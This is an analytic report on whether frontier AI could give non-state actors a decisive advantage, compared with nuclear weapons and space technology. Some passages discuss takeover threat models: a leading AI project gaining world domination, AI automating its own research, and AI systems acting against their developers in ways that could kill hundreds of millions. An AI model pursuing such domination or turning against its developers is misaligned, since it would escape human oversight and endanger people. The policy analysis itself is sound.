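# Could non-state actors gain a decisive advantage from frontier AI? A comparison with nuclear and space technology

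## What exactly is claimed, and what would count as a decisive advantage?

Only states have ever had nuclear weapons. The United States built the first in 1945, and nine states have them now. Space flight also began with governments, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. By contrast, private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and sell access to them, and some developers publish their systems for anyone to download. Many writers on security have concluded that terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors will find AI much easier to get than nuclear weapons, and some expect it to give such actors an advantage over states.

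A non-state actor is anyone who acts without direct ties to a government, such as a lone hacker, an insurgent army or Google. The claim varies greatly with which of these a writer means, how the writer defines AI, and how large the advantage is supposed to be.

### How people put the claim

*Democratizing Harm*, a 2021 Brookings Institution paper by Sarah Kreps, contains one of the plainest statements of the claim, that AI "could give nonstate actors asymmetric advantages over states". Kreps judged AI a much greater threat than nuclear proliferation, which she thought had been "comparatively easy" to deal with. Only a rich and capable state can muster the money, raw materials and scientific skill to build a bomb, and the powerful states that hold the technology have strong reasons to stop it spreading. AI, in her account, needs neither heavy capital nor specialised science. Some of the algorithms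 are open for anyone to adapt, and companies and universities do more of the development than governments do.

Kreps wrote before ChatGPT, and most of the AI in her paper is narrower than today's. It is software that flies and aims drones, finds weak points in computer networks, or produces disinformation. She used "asymmetric advantage" to mean something like a cheap drone that can hurt an army whose own weapons cost far more. Tran (2024) drew the same contrast three years later in *Leveling the Battlefield*, and grouped fighter aircraft with nuclear weapons as things only wealthy governments can afford.

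In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote that companies are driving AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear technology. They described Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and a handful of smaller firms as "far ahead of any analogous effort in government", and expected fierce competition to lead these companies to give national interests too little weight. AI would also be harder to control by treaty, they argued, because it is digital and hard to observe, whereas inspectors can count warheads, and because it moves too fast for the kind of treaty that took decades to negotiate. They said no one could yet answer with confidence whether AI would break nations' monopoly on mass violence, or whether it would let a few people make viruses as deadly as the weapons of great powers.

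*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats all three of Kissinger and Allison's differences as reasons why arms control for AI will be hard. The contrast is older than both papers. In a warning published in 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy observed that nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, rare materials and protected information, and he feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put comparable destruction within reach of individuals. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, quoted Joy's warning in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) and has the same fear about AI.

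Kreps says that AI needs little capital and no specialised science, while Kissinger and Allison say that only the United States and China have the talent, institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. These claims can both be true, because building such a model takes far more resources than using one.

### Building a model and running one

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given date. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now, so a group's "frontier AI" may be outdated a year later.

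Current models of this kind are neural networks, which are large webs of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are numbers called weights, and they largely determine what the model does with a given input. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights against examples until the model performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, divides training into pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from huge amounts of data, and post-training, which refines the result. Pre-training takes the most computing power. Once training ends, anyone who has the weights can run the model on new inputs. This is called inference, and the computing power it takes is called inference compute.

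Getting a single answer from a finished model costs very little compared with training it. The cost rises for someone who wants to run thousands of copies or have the model think for a long time about a hard problem. Bengio and colleagues report that using more computing power to run a model also makes it more capable, above all at complex reasoning in mathematics, software and science. Two people with identical weights may therefore get quite different results if one has more computing power.

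Outsiders can use a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls, such as a chat window, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and modify them, including to remove safeguards. (The developer of an open-source model also publishes the training data and code.) The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. If the lag is short, anyone with enough computers can soon do what only a leading company's customers could do before, and no developer can refuse their requests or cut off their access.

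AI is a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military or criminal uses. Nuclear technology is also dual-use, since the same physics underlies bombs and power stations, but AI has many more uses, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) treats this generality as the main difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Scholars who still borrow from nuclear policy tend to look for a choke point, an input that the technology requires and few suppliers control. Advanced chips are the usual candidate. Such a choke point affects training most directly. A group that rents a closed model or downloads an open one doesn't have to train it, but still needs some inference compute. For many purposes, it also needs tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as how to keep a cell culture alive.

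### Outside actors and AI developers

Kreps notes that corporations count as non-state actors in some settings, but limits her paper to actors with malicious aims: hackers, terrorists, insurgents, militias and drug traffickers. Kissinger and Allison are mostly concerned with corporations. The two papers therefore make different claims, one that AI strengthens malicious actors against states and the other that it strengthens corporations against states. These claims need different evidence, though readers who compare the papers could mistake them for a single claim about non-state actors.

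An outside actor is a non-state actor, such as an armed group, a criminal gang or an individual, that obtains AI others have built. For such an actor, the claim is about diffusion, the spread of capability from the few who can build it to the many who might misuse it. The outsider gains because it can catch up, with few resources, to opponents who used to be far ahead. It can gain even if its opponents have the same tool, as long as the tool helps the weaker side more.

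AI developers, the companies that train frontier models, are also non-state actors, but states license and tax them, and can coerce them because their offices, staff and data centres are in known places. For a developer, the claim is about concentration, meaning that the company holds a capability nobody else has yet, including its own government. The nuclear comparison here raises the question of who controls the technology as well as who has it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplies much of the vocabulary in this area, distinguishes the people who build a powerful technology from the people who decide what happens to it. The scientists and engineers who made the atomic bomb worked under the orders of the US military, whereas an AI company's engineers answer first to the company.

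The two claims are also in tension, because the faster frontier capabilities reach outside actors, the harder it is for any one developer to keep a long lead. A very short lag would strengthen worries about terrorists and, other things being equal, ease worries about an all-powerful company. It would therefore be a mistake to combine the evidence for both claims as if it supported one conclusion.

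### Three grades of advantage

Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the largest kind of lead, which Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014) defines as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". He asked whether one AI project might get so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future, and he thought the answer depended largely on how fast AI improves. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, the leading project might finish before the runner-up has begun. If this takes decades, several projects will probably get there together. For comparison, he looked at races for bombs and space technology, in which every entrant was a state and the leader was typically ahead by a few months to a few years.

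The definition requires domination of the whole world, so defeating one government is not enough. The advantage is also relative to what everyone else has. The EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Later writers have added that the advantage must last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes an actor that prevails in every form of power indefinitely, and mentions that some people expect AI to make this possible even against nuclear deterrence.

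Even the American monopoly on atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949 is a doubtful case. Bostrom thought that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage then, or been in a position to get one. Some readers in the discussion under Grace's summary agreed, while another doubted that a few bombs would have stopped a country that had survived the German invasion. Grace commented that the United States might have dominated the world that way, but that any small group within the project would have found it hard to do the same.

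*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage. On this view, AI first takes over AI research, which turns a small lead into a growing one, and then designs weapons that can disarm every rival at little risk. The first actor could be a company, and Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which reuses Bostrom's definition, considers companies alongside single governments and coalitions. An outside actor is unlikely to be first, because someone who uses AI that others have built is already behind them, and even a thief who copied the weights would at best start level with the victim.

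Much of the evidence offered for a decisive advantage concerns one of two lesser things. One is a local advantage, which helps an actor win fights or commit crimes in one place without changing who rules the world. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that Boko Haram, the jihadist group from north-eastern Nigeria, has integrated AI into its combat and day-to-day operations. If that helps the group take a town or escape an army patrol, people there will suffer, but the advantage is still local. Most of the asymmetric advantages in Kreps's paper also seem to be local.

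Mass-harm capability is the ability to kill or disrupt on a very large scale, whether or not this brings the actor any power. Amodei describes an AI model guiding a person of average skill, over weeks or months, through making and releasing a biological weapon. Such an attack might kill millions of people, but the attacker would not gain political power. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, frontier developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack as a credible concern.

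Other writers also distinguish destruction from domination. Amodei has one chapter on "misuse for destruction" by individuals and small groups and another on "misuse for seizing power", which he expects mainly from larger and more established actors. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) makes a similar distinction for AI systems that act against their developers. It proposes the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", because a system could kill hundreds of millions of people without being able to rule the survivors.

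Mass-harm capability does not rank neatly between the other two, because a cult with a deadly virus might be unable to hold a single village, while a militia that holds a province may have no means of killing a million people. The one real connection is blackmail. An actor who can credibly threaten mass death may extract concessions from a government, which is a form of power, though far short of world domination.

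### The argument in four premises

None of these authors sets out the full argument step by step. A version that ends in a decisive advantage for non-state actors needs something like the following:

1. Only states have nuclear and space capabilities.
2. Actors other than states can get access to frontier AI.
3. Access to frontier AI brings a capability comparable to that of the leading states and companies.
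4. That capability is enough to overcome states.

If these premises hold, AI can give non-state actors a decisive advantage that nuclear and space technology never gave them. Premises 2 to 4 are enough to support the claim about AI. Premise 1 is meant to explain why history is not reassuring. If the bomb stayed with states for reasons that do not apply to AI, eighty years without a terrorist nuclear power prove little about AI. It therefore matters whether the bomb stayed with states mainly because of scarce materials or because of deliberate policy. It also matters whether states are still the only major actors in space. If private firms now have a large presence there but have not gained power over governments, the contrast with AI weakens. Other dual-use technologies provide a further check, since some of them did reach armed groups and criminals, and we can examine how that affected the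 balance of power.

Premise 2 is almost true by definition for an AI developer. For outside actors, it depends on how they can rent, download or steal a model, and on how long the lag is. It could become less true if governments found controls for AI that work as well as nuclear non-proliferation has.

Premise 3 raises the question of what an actor needs besides the model, such as inference compute, money, skilled people and tacit knowledge. The answer depends partly on uplift, which is how much better someone does a task with AI than with the other means available. Researchers measure this by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have, for example, only the internet. What armed groups, criminals and novices have managed so far is also evidence, but it dates quickly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (November 2025) found no sign that AI let small groups seriously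 threaten a nation's survival, but added that this might only reflect the technology at the time. A claim that AI "could" empower such groups may refer to this year's models or to those of 2035, and the two claims need different evidence.

Premise 4 has to be stated separately for each kind of actor. An armed group would have to defeat or coerce a state, possibly a nuclear-armed one, while a company would have to prevail over the government that can send police to its data centres. The word "overcome" is also vague. If it means only "kill many citizens of", premise 4 is much easier to defend, but the conclusion is then about mass harm rather than power.

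In a reply that appears with Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through one country or coalition, and that a small group with a technical lead will still do further research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Another participant objected that the team would not need to outproduce the whole economy, and that matching the armies of the northern hemisphere might be enough. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He allowed that a rapid jump in capability could be an exception if it took the rest of the world by surprise. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect AI to make such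 a jump once it can do its own research. Amadori and colleagues also describe a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work without producing military technology that would let one actor prevail over all others.

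## Why have nuclear weapons stayed in the hands of states?

The nine nuclear-armed states are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that there were 12,187 warheads in the world in January 2026. Only states have nuclear weapons because making them is too hard for anyone else. Some of the tasks involved are much harder than others, and the hardest for anyone outside government is getting the fissile material.

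### Fissile material

Every nuclear explosive needs a fissile material, meaning one that can sustain an explosive chain reaction (Friess, Kütt and colleagues, *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*). The two common ones are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, neither of which can simply be mined.

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the fissile kind. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically the same and very slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, but each pass through a machine separates the two kinds only a little, so a plant has to repeat the step many times, usually in long chains of centrifuges. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, classes uranium as highly enriched if it contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. Reactors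 produce it by irradiating uranium fuel, and a reprocessing plant then has to separate it from the highly radioactive waste in the used fuel.

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material at which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, and for highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) calls it a mistake to treat these figures as the minimum for a bomb, as many writers do. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about its adversaries, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore notes that it is already short of money.

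At the start of 2025 the world held about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. The plutonium alone comes to about 71,000 significant quantities. States without nuclear weapons own less than 3 per cent of the total, all of it under international safeguards and most of it Japanese plutonium. Nuclear-armed states own the rest, and international inspectors see little of their uranium. On IPFM's figures, less than 1 per cent of the world's highly enriched uranium is under safeguards. A group would have to get past a nuclear-armed state's guards to steal from these stocks, and would need an industrial plant to make its own material.

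Enrichment and reprocessing plants are hard to hide because they give off detectable emissions or need large, visible buildings, whereas a weapon can be assembled in a small laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (David M. Allison and Herzog, 2025) gives this as the reason monitoring has long focused on nuclear material. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that other countries can easily notice reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists moving across borders. It also describes reprocessing and enrichment to bomb grade as having no peaceful purpose, which goes too far, since Britain and France have declared more than 200 tonnes of plutonium as civilian. A country can legally own a reprocessing plant, so inspectors have to watch what happens to the plant's output.

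### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after analysts' term for any further state that might get the bomb. None of the three had experience of weapons work. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give information away through facial expressions.

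They finished their design at the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2025) describe the design as a "credible nuclear weapon". James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

The project also estimated what an Nth country would have to spend, and the largest expense was producing plutonium. A reactor and the plants to process uranium and plutonium would cost about $60 million at the prices of the time. Running them would take several hundred people, 100 tons of uranium and about $10 million a year. These figures were for a country making five to ten weapons annually, so a group that wanted a single bomb could manage with less. It would still need industrial facilities to produce the plutonium, even though three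 people had been enough to design the weapon.

The experiment is limited as evidence about terrorists. The three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and Frank doubted that just any three could have done it. They could also use Livermore's library and computers. Above all, they never built anything. Frank thought that passing on real understanding was much harder than passing on blueprints, and the National Security Archive connects his remark to tacit knowledge, in this case the practical skill of engineers and machinists. Selden said decades later that a terrorist group could make a bomb if it was "really technically savvy" and had "a lot of resources". The experiment does show that secrecy about design could not have kept the bomb from a determined government for long.

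### The nuclear states that never appeared

Many officials in the 1960s expected the bomb to spread quickly. In February 1963, US defence secretary Robert McNamara gave President Kennedy a secret study listing eight more states that might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Many others could follow as costs fell, according to Asterisk magazine's account of the study. A month later Kennedy warned publicly of 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s.

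Four states already had nuclear weapons, and the eight on McNamara's list would have brought the total to twelve. By 1973, only China and Israel had joined the original four. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built six warheads and later dismantled them. The other four states on the list never built nuclear weapons, though Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on it, did. More than fifty years after McNamara's date, nine states have nuclear weapons.

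Some forecasts were more accurate. A US intelligence estimate of June 1963, also published by the National Security Archive, expected no "widespread proliferation" over the following ten years. But *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), which surveyed forecasts from the start of the Cold War onwards, found that most were too pessimistic. One reason was the belief that any country able to build a bomb would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960, when there were very few cases to go on, that "no country has resisted the temptation" once it had the physical ability.

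### Why most governments held back

Carl Robichaud, who helps run a philanthropic programme on nuclear weapons, argues in Asterisk that most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the bomb and decided against it. The best-known reason for their restraint is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Members that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to share the technology. The others promised not to acquire weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards, which are inspections and records of nuclear material meant to reveal any diversion to weapons. In return, they were offered help with civilian nuclear power, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament but set no date. The treaty was weak at first, and France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all stayed out.

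Governments added most of the controls after India's 1974 nuclear test. The main exporters of nuclear equipment agreed on a list of goods that they would sell only under safeguards, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear programme that inspectors had largely missed. In response, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but it is in force only in the 140 or so states that have accepted it. Safeguards also differ by country. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that in India, Israel and Pakistan they cover only specified items, and that the five nuclear powers inside the Non-Proliferation Treaty voluntarily offer selected facilities for safeguards.

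Alliances also limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that gave up plans for nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union kept its own allies from pursuing them. The threat of sanctions or attack deterred other states, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

Cost only partly explains why nuclear weapons have stayed in the hands of states. North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa all built them without being among the richest countries. Controls can make a weapons program more expensive and delay it by years, but Robichaud thinks a careful and patient cheater would probably evade them. Allison and Herzog count about ten technologically advanced treaty members that know the whole process of making nuclear fuel but have not built a weapon. The best explanation seems to be that these countries don't want one, partly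 because of alliances, sanctions and the treaty.

In the 1960s, a US government Committee on Nuclear Proliferation thought other countries were unlikely to forgo nuclear weapons indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race. The race continued for more than two decades, and nearly all of them abstained anyway. This restraint may not last. CNAS (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, calls prevention relatively successful so far but examines South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as potential proliferators. Two of those are American allies, and their restraint may depend partly on whether they continue to trust American protection.

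Hardly any of this would restrain a terrorist group. It has no ally to protect it and no treaty membership to lose, and it may want a bomb very much. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear weapons or material in the 1990s and failed because they could not get what they needed. Lack of demand can therefore explain why there are nine nuclear states instead of thirty, but why no group has nuclear weapons has more to do with supply. Low demand among states also limits the supply to groups, because each government that does without weapons material leaves one fewer place where a group could steal or buy it.

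### The Khan network

The nearest thing to a private market in nuclear weapons technology was the network around Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch company that served Urenco, a European enrichment firm. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for its bomb. From the 1980s, he and a loose group of engineers and traders in several countries sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya also received weapon design documents. In October 2003, Western governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later.

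All the known customers of A. Q. Khan's network were states, and there is no public evidence that it sold to terrorists. One likely reason is that it mostly sold machinery for making fissile material, which is of little use to a buyer without a large site, a trained workforce and years of safety from attack. Even Libya, which had oil money and its own territory, had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its weapons programme.

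It is also unclear how private the network was. Khan ran a state laboratory, and although Pakistan's government denied authorising his sales, many analysts doubt that he could have dealt with North Korea without the military's help. Non-state actors did trade in nuclear technology, but their leading figure got his expertise and much of what he sold from a government programme.

The affair exposed a gap in the rules. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the recognised nuclear powers had promised not to transfer weapons to anyone, but each country largely decided for itself how to police private traders. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure related materials and control their export. The committee that monitors compliance has no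 inspectors of its own, so enforcement depends on each country's laws and police.

### Is nuclear terrorism likely?

In *Nuclear Terrorism*, published the same year, Graham Allison judged that a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within a decade was more likely than not if governments stayed on their existing course. Al-Qaeda had shown that it wanted a bomb, and retired Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden in 2001. Russia had huge stocks of weapons and material, some badly guarded since the Soviet collapse. A group that obtained enough highly enriched uranium might build a crude device and smuggle it into the country in ordinary cargo. But Allison also called such an attack preventable, because a nuclear explosion requires fissile material and governments could lock that material up.

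The political scientist John Mueller replied in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that the plot has far too many steps. He listed about twenty, all of which a group would have to complete. It would have to find insiders willing to hand over the material, avoid swindlers and police stings, and move the material across borders. Then it would need a skilled team to work in secret for months, a device that went off, and a way to get it to the target. Suppose the group has an even chance at each step, which Mueller considered generous. Its chance of completing all twenty is

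(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million. If the chance at each step is one in three, the result is about one in 3.5 billion. A hundred separate attempts at the more generous odds would still have only about one chance in 10,000 of producing a single success.

Using the same figure for every step assumes that the steps are independent, so that a group that has passed ten is no more likely than a beginner to pass the eleventh. In practice, a group that has bribed a guard, moved the uranium and kept its secret is probably unusually capable or has an official helping it. Suppose one group in a hundred has a 90 per cent chance at every step and the other ninety-nine have 50 per cent. The average chance per step is still close to a half, but the strong group completes all twenty steps about 12 per cent of the time. A group picked at random then has about a one in 800 chance of completing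 them, more than a thousand times Mueller's figure. The number of steps also depends partly on how one divides up the plot, and ten steps at even odds would give one in 1,024.

Mueller's one in a million is best read as an illustration of how quickly a series of small obstacles reduces the odds of success. If Allison's 50 per cent risk had applied in every decade, the chance of getting from 2004 to 2026 without an attack would have been only about 22 per cent. The absence of an attack therefore counts against his estimate, though not conclusively, and governments improved security at many sites after he wrote, which may have lowered the risk. Thefts are probably better evidence than either calculation. Publicly known seizures of stolen weapons-usable material have involved at most a few kilograms, well short of a significant quantity of uranium. Mueller seems closer to the truth so far, mainly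 because the early steps of obtaining the material have proved so hard.

### Could AI weaken these barriers?

An AI model can offer knowledge and planning, but these were never the scarcest requirements for a nuclear weapon. For *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) spent a year surveying and interviewing specialists about how AI might affect weapons of mass destruction over the next five to ten years. They sum up the nuclear part as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". AI could help with simulations, component design or covert purchasing, but it cannot produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium. States with their own laboratories and classified data stand to gain most. Many specialists thought that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers.

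Some of this may soon be out of date. Bajema and Zarka expect the need for tacit knowledge to shrink if AI takes on more hands-on work through robots, and AI models have improved a great deal since September 2025. But the need for uranium and a plant to process it does not depend on how capable the model is.

Allison and Herzog are more worried, but about states. They model a race between concealment and detection. The index P represents technologies that help a state hide a weapons programme, including AI and 3D printing, and the index D represents the means of finding it. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so detection begins well ahead. P rises along an S-shaped curve towards 120. It has a ceiling because, even with superintelligent help, "throughput and material constraints bound capabilities". D rises in two small steps, in years three and seven, because governments tend to improve detection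 only after a crisis. The larger P − D is, the less likely anyone is to notice a secret programme, although the chance of detection never falls below 10 per cent.

The model's assumed rate is about one attempt by a state at a secret programme every twenty years. In one version, the rate can quadruple once concealment is far ahead of detection. The table gives the resulting chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

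| AI scenario and initial doubling time of concealment tools | Constant rate of attempts | More attempts as detection falls behind | More attempts, but large early investment in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited, 3 years | 16% | 16% | under 1% |
| Disruptive, about 2 years | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative, 7 months | 33% | 76% | 59% |

The 76 per cent depends heavily on the assumption about behaviour. If the rate of attempts stayed constant, the model would average only half an attempt per decade, and detection would catch at least a tenth of those. The chance of an undetected programme therefore could not exceed about 36 per cent, however well governments concealed their work. The rest of the 76 per cent comes from assuming that more governments would try. Allison and Herzog describe the model as a way to structure analysis, not a prediction, and nobody has measured the two indices.

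The model also does not include terrorists. Most of the attempts in it come from the ten or so advanced states that already know the fuel process, each with a 0.5 per cent chance a year of starting a secret programme. A group without a reactor or an enrichment plant has no comparable programme to hide. The danger from such groups would rise indirectly if AI helped more states to build weapons, because there would be more stocks to steal or buy from.

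### How far premise 1 holds

Premise 1 holds without exception for the weapons themselves. It is less accurate for the technology around them, since Khan's associates dealt in centrifuges and companies such as Urenco enrich uranium commercially. Commercial enrichment companies are the closest nuclear counterpart to AI developers, but they work under government licence and inspection. During the Second World War, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the American reactors that made plutonium for the bomb, but the government owned the plutonium.

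Fissile material is scarce for physical reasons, but governments still had to guard it, and it took them decades and several failures to build the present controls. If enrichment and reprocessing had spread as widely as people feared in 1963, many more sites would now hold material worth stealing. Kreps's view that nuclear proliferation was "comparatively easy" to deal with understates how much the outcome depended on government effort.

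Knowledge of how to design a nuclear bomb spread, but no non-state group got one as a result. This history is reassuring about AI only if AI also depends on an input that stays scarce and easy to guard after the knowledge spreads. Robichaud suggests the computing power needed for training, but unlike plutonium, a trained model is a file that can be copied.

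## Is space technology still confined to states?

Private companies now fly most of the rockets that reach orbit and own most of the working satellites, so premise 1 is out of date for space. It was roughly true in the 1960s, when governments controlled every rocket that could reach orbit, many of them adapted ballistic missiles. A few private satellites existed even then. The American telephone company AT&T owned Telstar 1, which relayed live television across the Atlantic in 1962, but had to pay NASA to launch it.

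### From state programmes to companies

Europe's Arianespace, founded in 1980, was the first company to sell launches commercially. In 1982 a Texas firm, Space Services, launched a privately funded rocket that reached space but not orbit. The firm needed approvals from several US agencies, including an arms export licence, and in 1984 Congress simplified the process by creating a commercial launch licence. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the US government took most commercial satellites off the shuttle, which gave private rockets more customers. American spy satellites had photographed the Soviet Union since 1960, but the law that opened the way for US companies to sell sharp satellite pictures came only in 1992. Ikonos, a commercial satellite launched in 1999, could pick out objects about a metre across.

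Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002. Its first rocket failed three times before reaching orbit in 2008, and a NASA cargo contract worth $1.6 billion rescued the company a few months later. SpaceX went on to land and reuse the lower stage of its next rocket, the Falcon 9, which made launches much cheaper. In 2019 it began launching large numbers of satellites into low orbit for Starlink, its internet service.

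BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review* counts 325 orbital launches in 2025. SpaceX made 165 of them, or 51 per cent, and carried 85 per cent of the year's spacecraft, most of them its own. BryceTech attributes 87 per cent of launches to commercial providers, while Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country* puts the commercial share at 70 per cent, up from 55 per cent in 2022. The two figures probably differ because BryceTech seems to count China's main launch company, which is state-owned, as commercial.

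SpaceX's share of satellites is larger still. On 26 November 2026, *Satellite statistics*, which the astronomer Jonathan McDowell keeps on Jonathan's Space Pages, listed 17,316 active satellites. SpaceX's Starlinks made up 11,177 of these, or 65 per cent by number and 54 per cent by mass. *Launch monster* (Wall, 2026) reports that by June 2026 SpaceX had launched more satellites than everyone else in history combined.

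Other private firms are also reaching orbit. Seven Chinese firms flew rockets in 2025, Aviation Week reports, and Skyroot made the first private Indian orbital launch in July 2026, according to Milbank (2026). Companies other than SpaceX carried 31 per cent of spacecraft between April and June 2026, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026). That was about twice their share for 2025. However, many satellite operators that compete with Starlink still have to buy launches from SpaceX, and Reuters reports that Starlink's own satellites are taking up a growing share of SpaceX's launches.

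### The law that ties companies to states

When governments negotiated the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for states, while the United States wanted to let companies like AT&T operate there. As a compromise, Article VI allows private activity but makes each state internationally responsible for what its companies do in space. Their activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". This is stricter than ordinary international law, under which a government is usually not responsible for what private citizens do unless it directs them.

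Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a launching state must also pay for any damage its space object does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. A government that lets a company launch therefore takes on an open-ended risk, which gives it a reason to check the rocket first.

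Governments check private space activity through national licences. In the United States, the FAA licenses launches, including those that American companies make abroad, and two other agencies license satellites' radio frequencies and cameras. In January 2018, a company called Swarm launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket, although the radio regulator had refused to approve them because they might be too small to track. The regulator found out, and Swarm paid $900,000 to settle the case. An unlicensed operator can evidently reach orbit, but it's hard to stay there unnoticed, and governments can still act against the company's staff and bank accounts on the ground.

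The space scientist Moriba Jah reads Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty to mean that no entity may operate in space without authorization. But the treaty doesn't specify how closely governments must supervise private operators, and it has no inspectors, so a company could look for a lenient government. The West German firm OTRAG tried something like this in the 1970s, when it tested cheap rockets in Zaire. Zaire expelled it in 1979 under foreign pressure, mainly from the Soviet Union. OTRAG then moved to Libya, where its work also alarmed Western governments, and it never reached orbit.

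OTRAG worried governments because a rocket that can launch a satellite can also deliver a warhead if it is fitted with a different guidance system and a heat-resistant nose. In 1987 seven Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime to limit exports of such rockets. It now has 35 members, but China, Iran and North Korea are not among them. The regime is an understanding between governments, not a treaty, and each member applies the shared rules through its own export licences. The strictest rules cover complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The regime's founders chose 500 kilograms because a simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly that much. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of these systems and all exports of factories for making them. Space rockets fall under the same rules as missiles, so SpaceX can launch a satellite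 for a foreign customer much more easily than it can sell that customer the rocket.

### Starlink in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best test so far of how much power a private space company can have. Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink, and Musk announced ten hours later that the service was active. By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals, according to Reuters (2025). Troops used them to talk to commanders, aim artillery and send video from drones, and the government used them to reach state records it had moved to the cloud.

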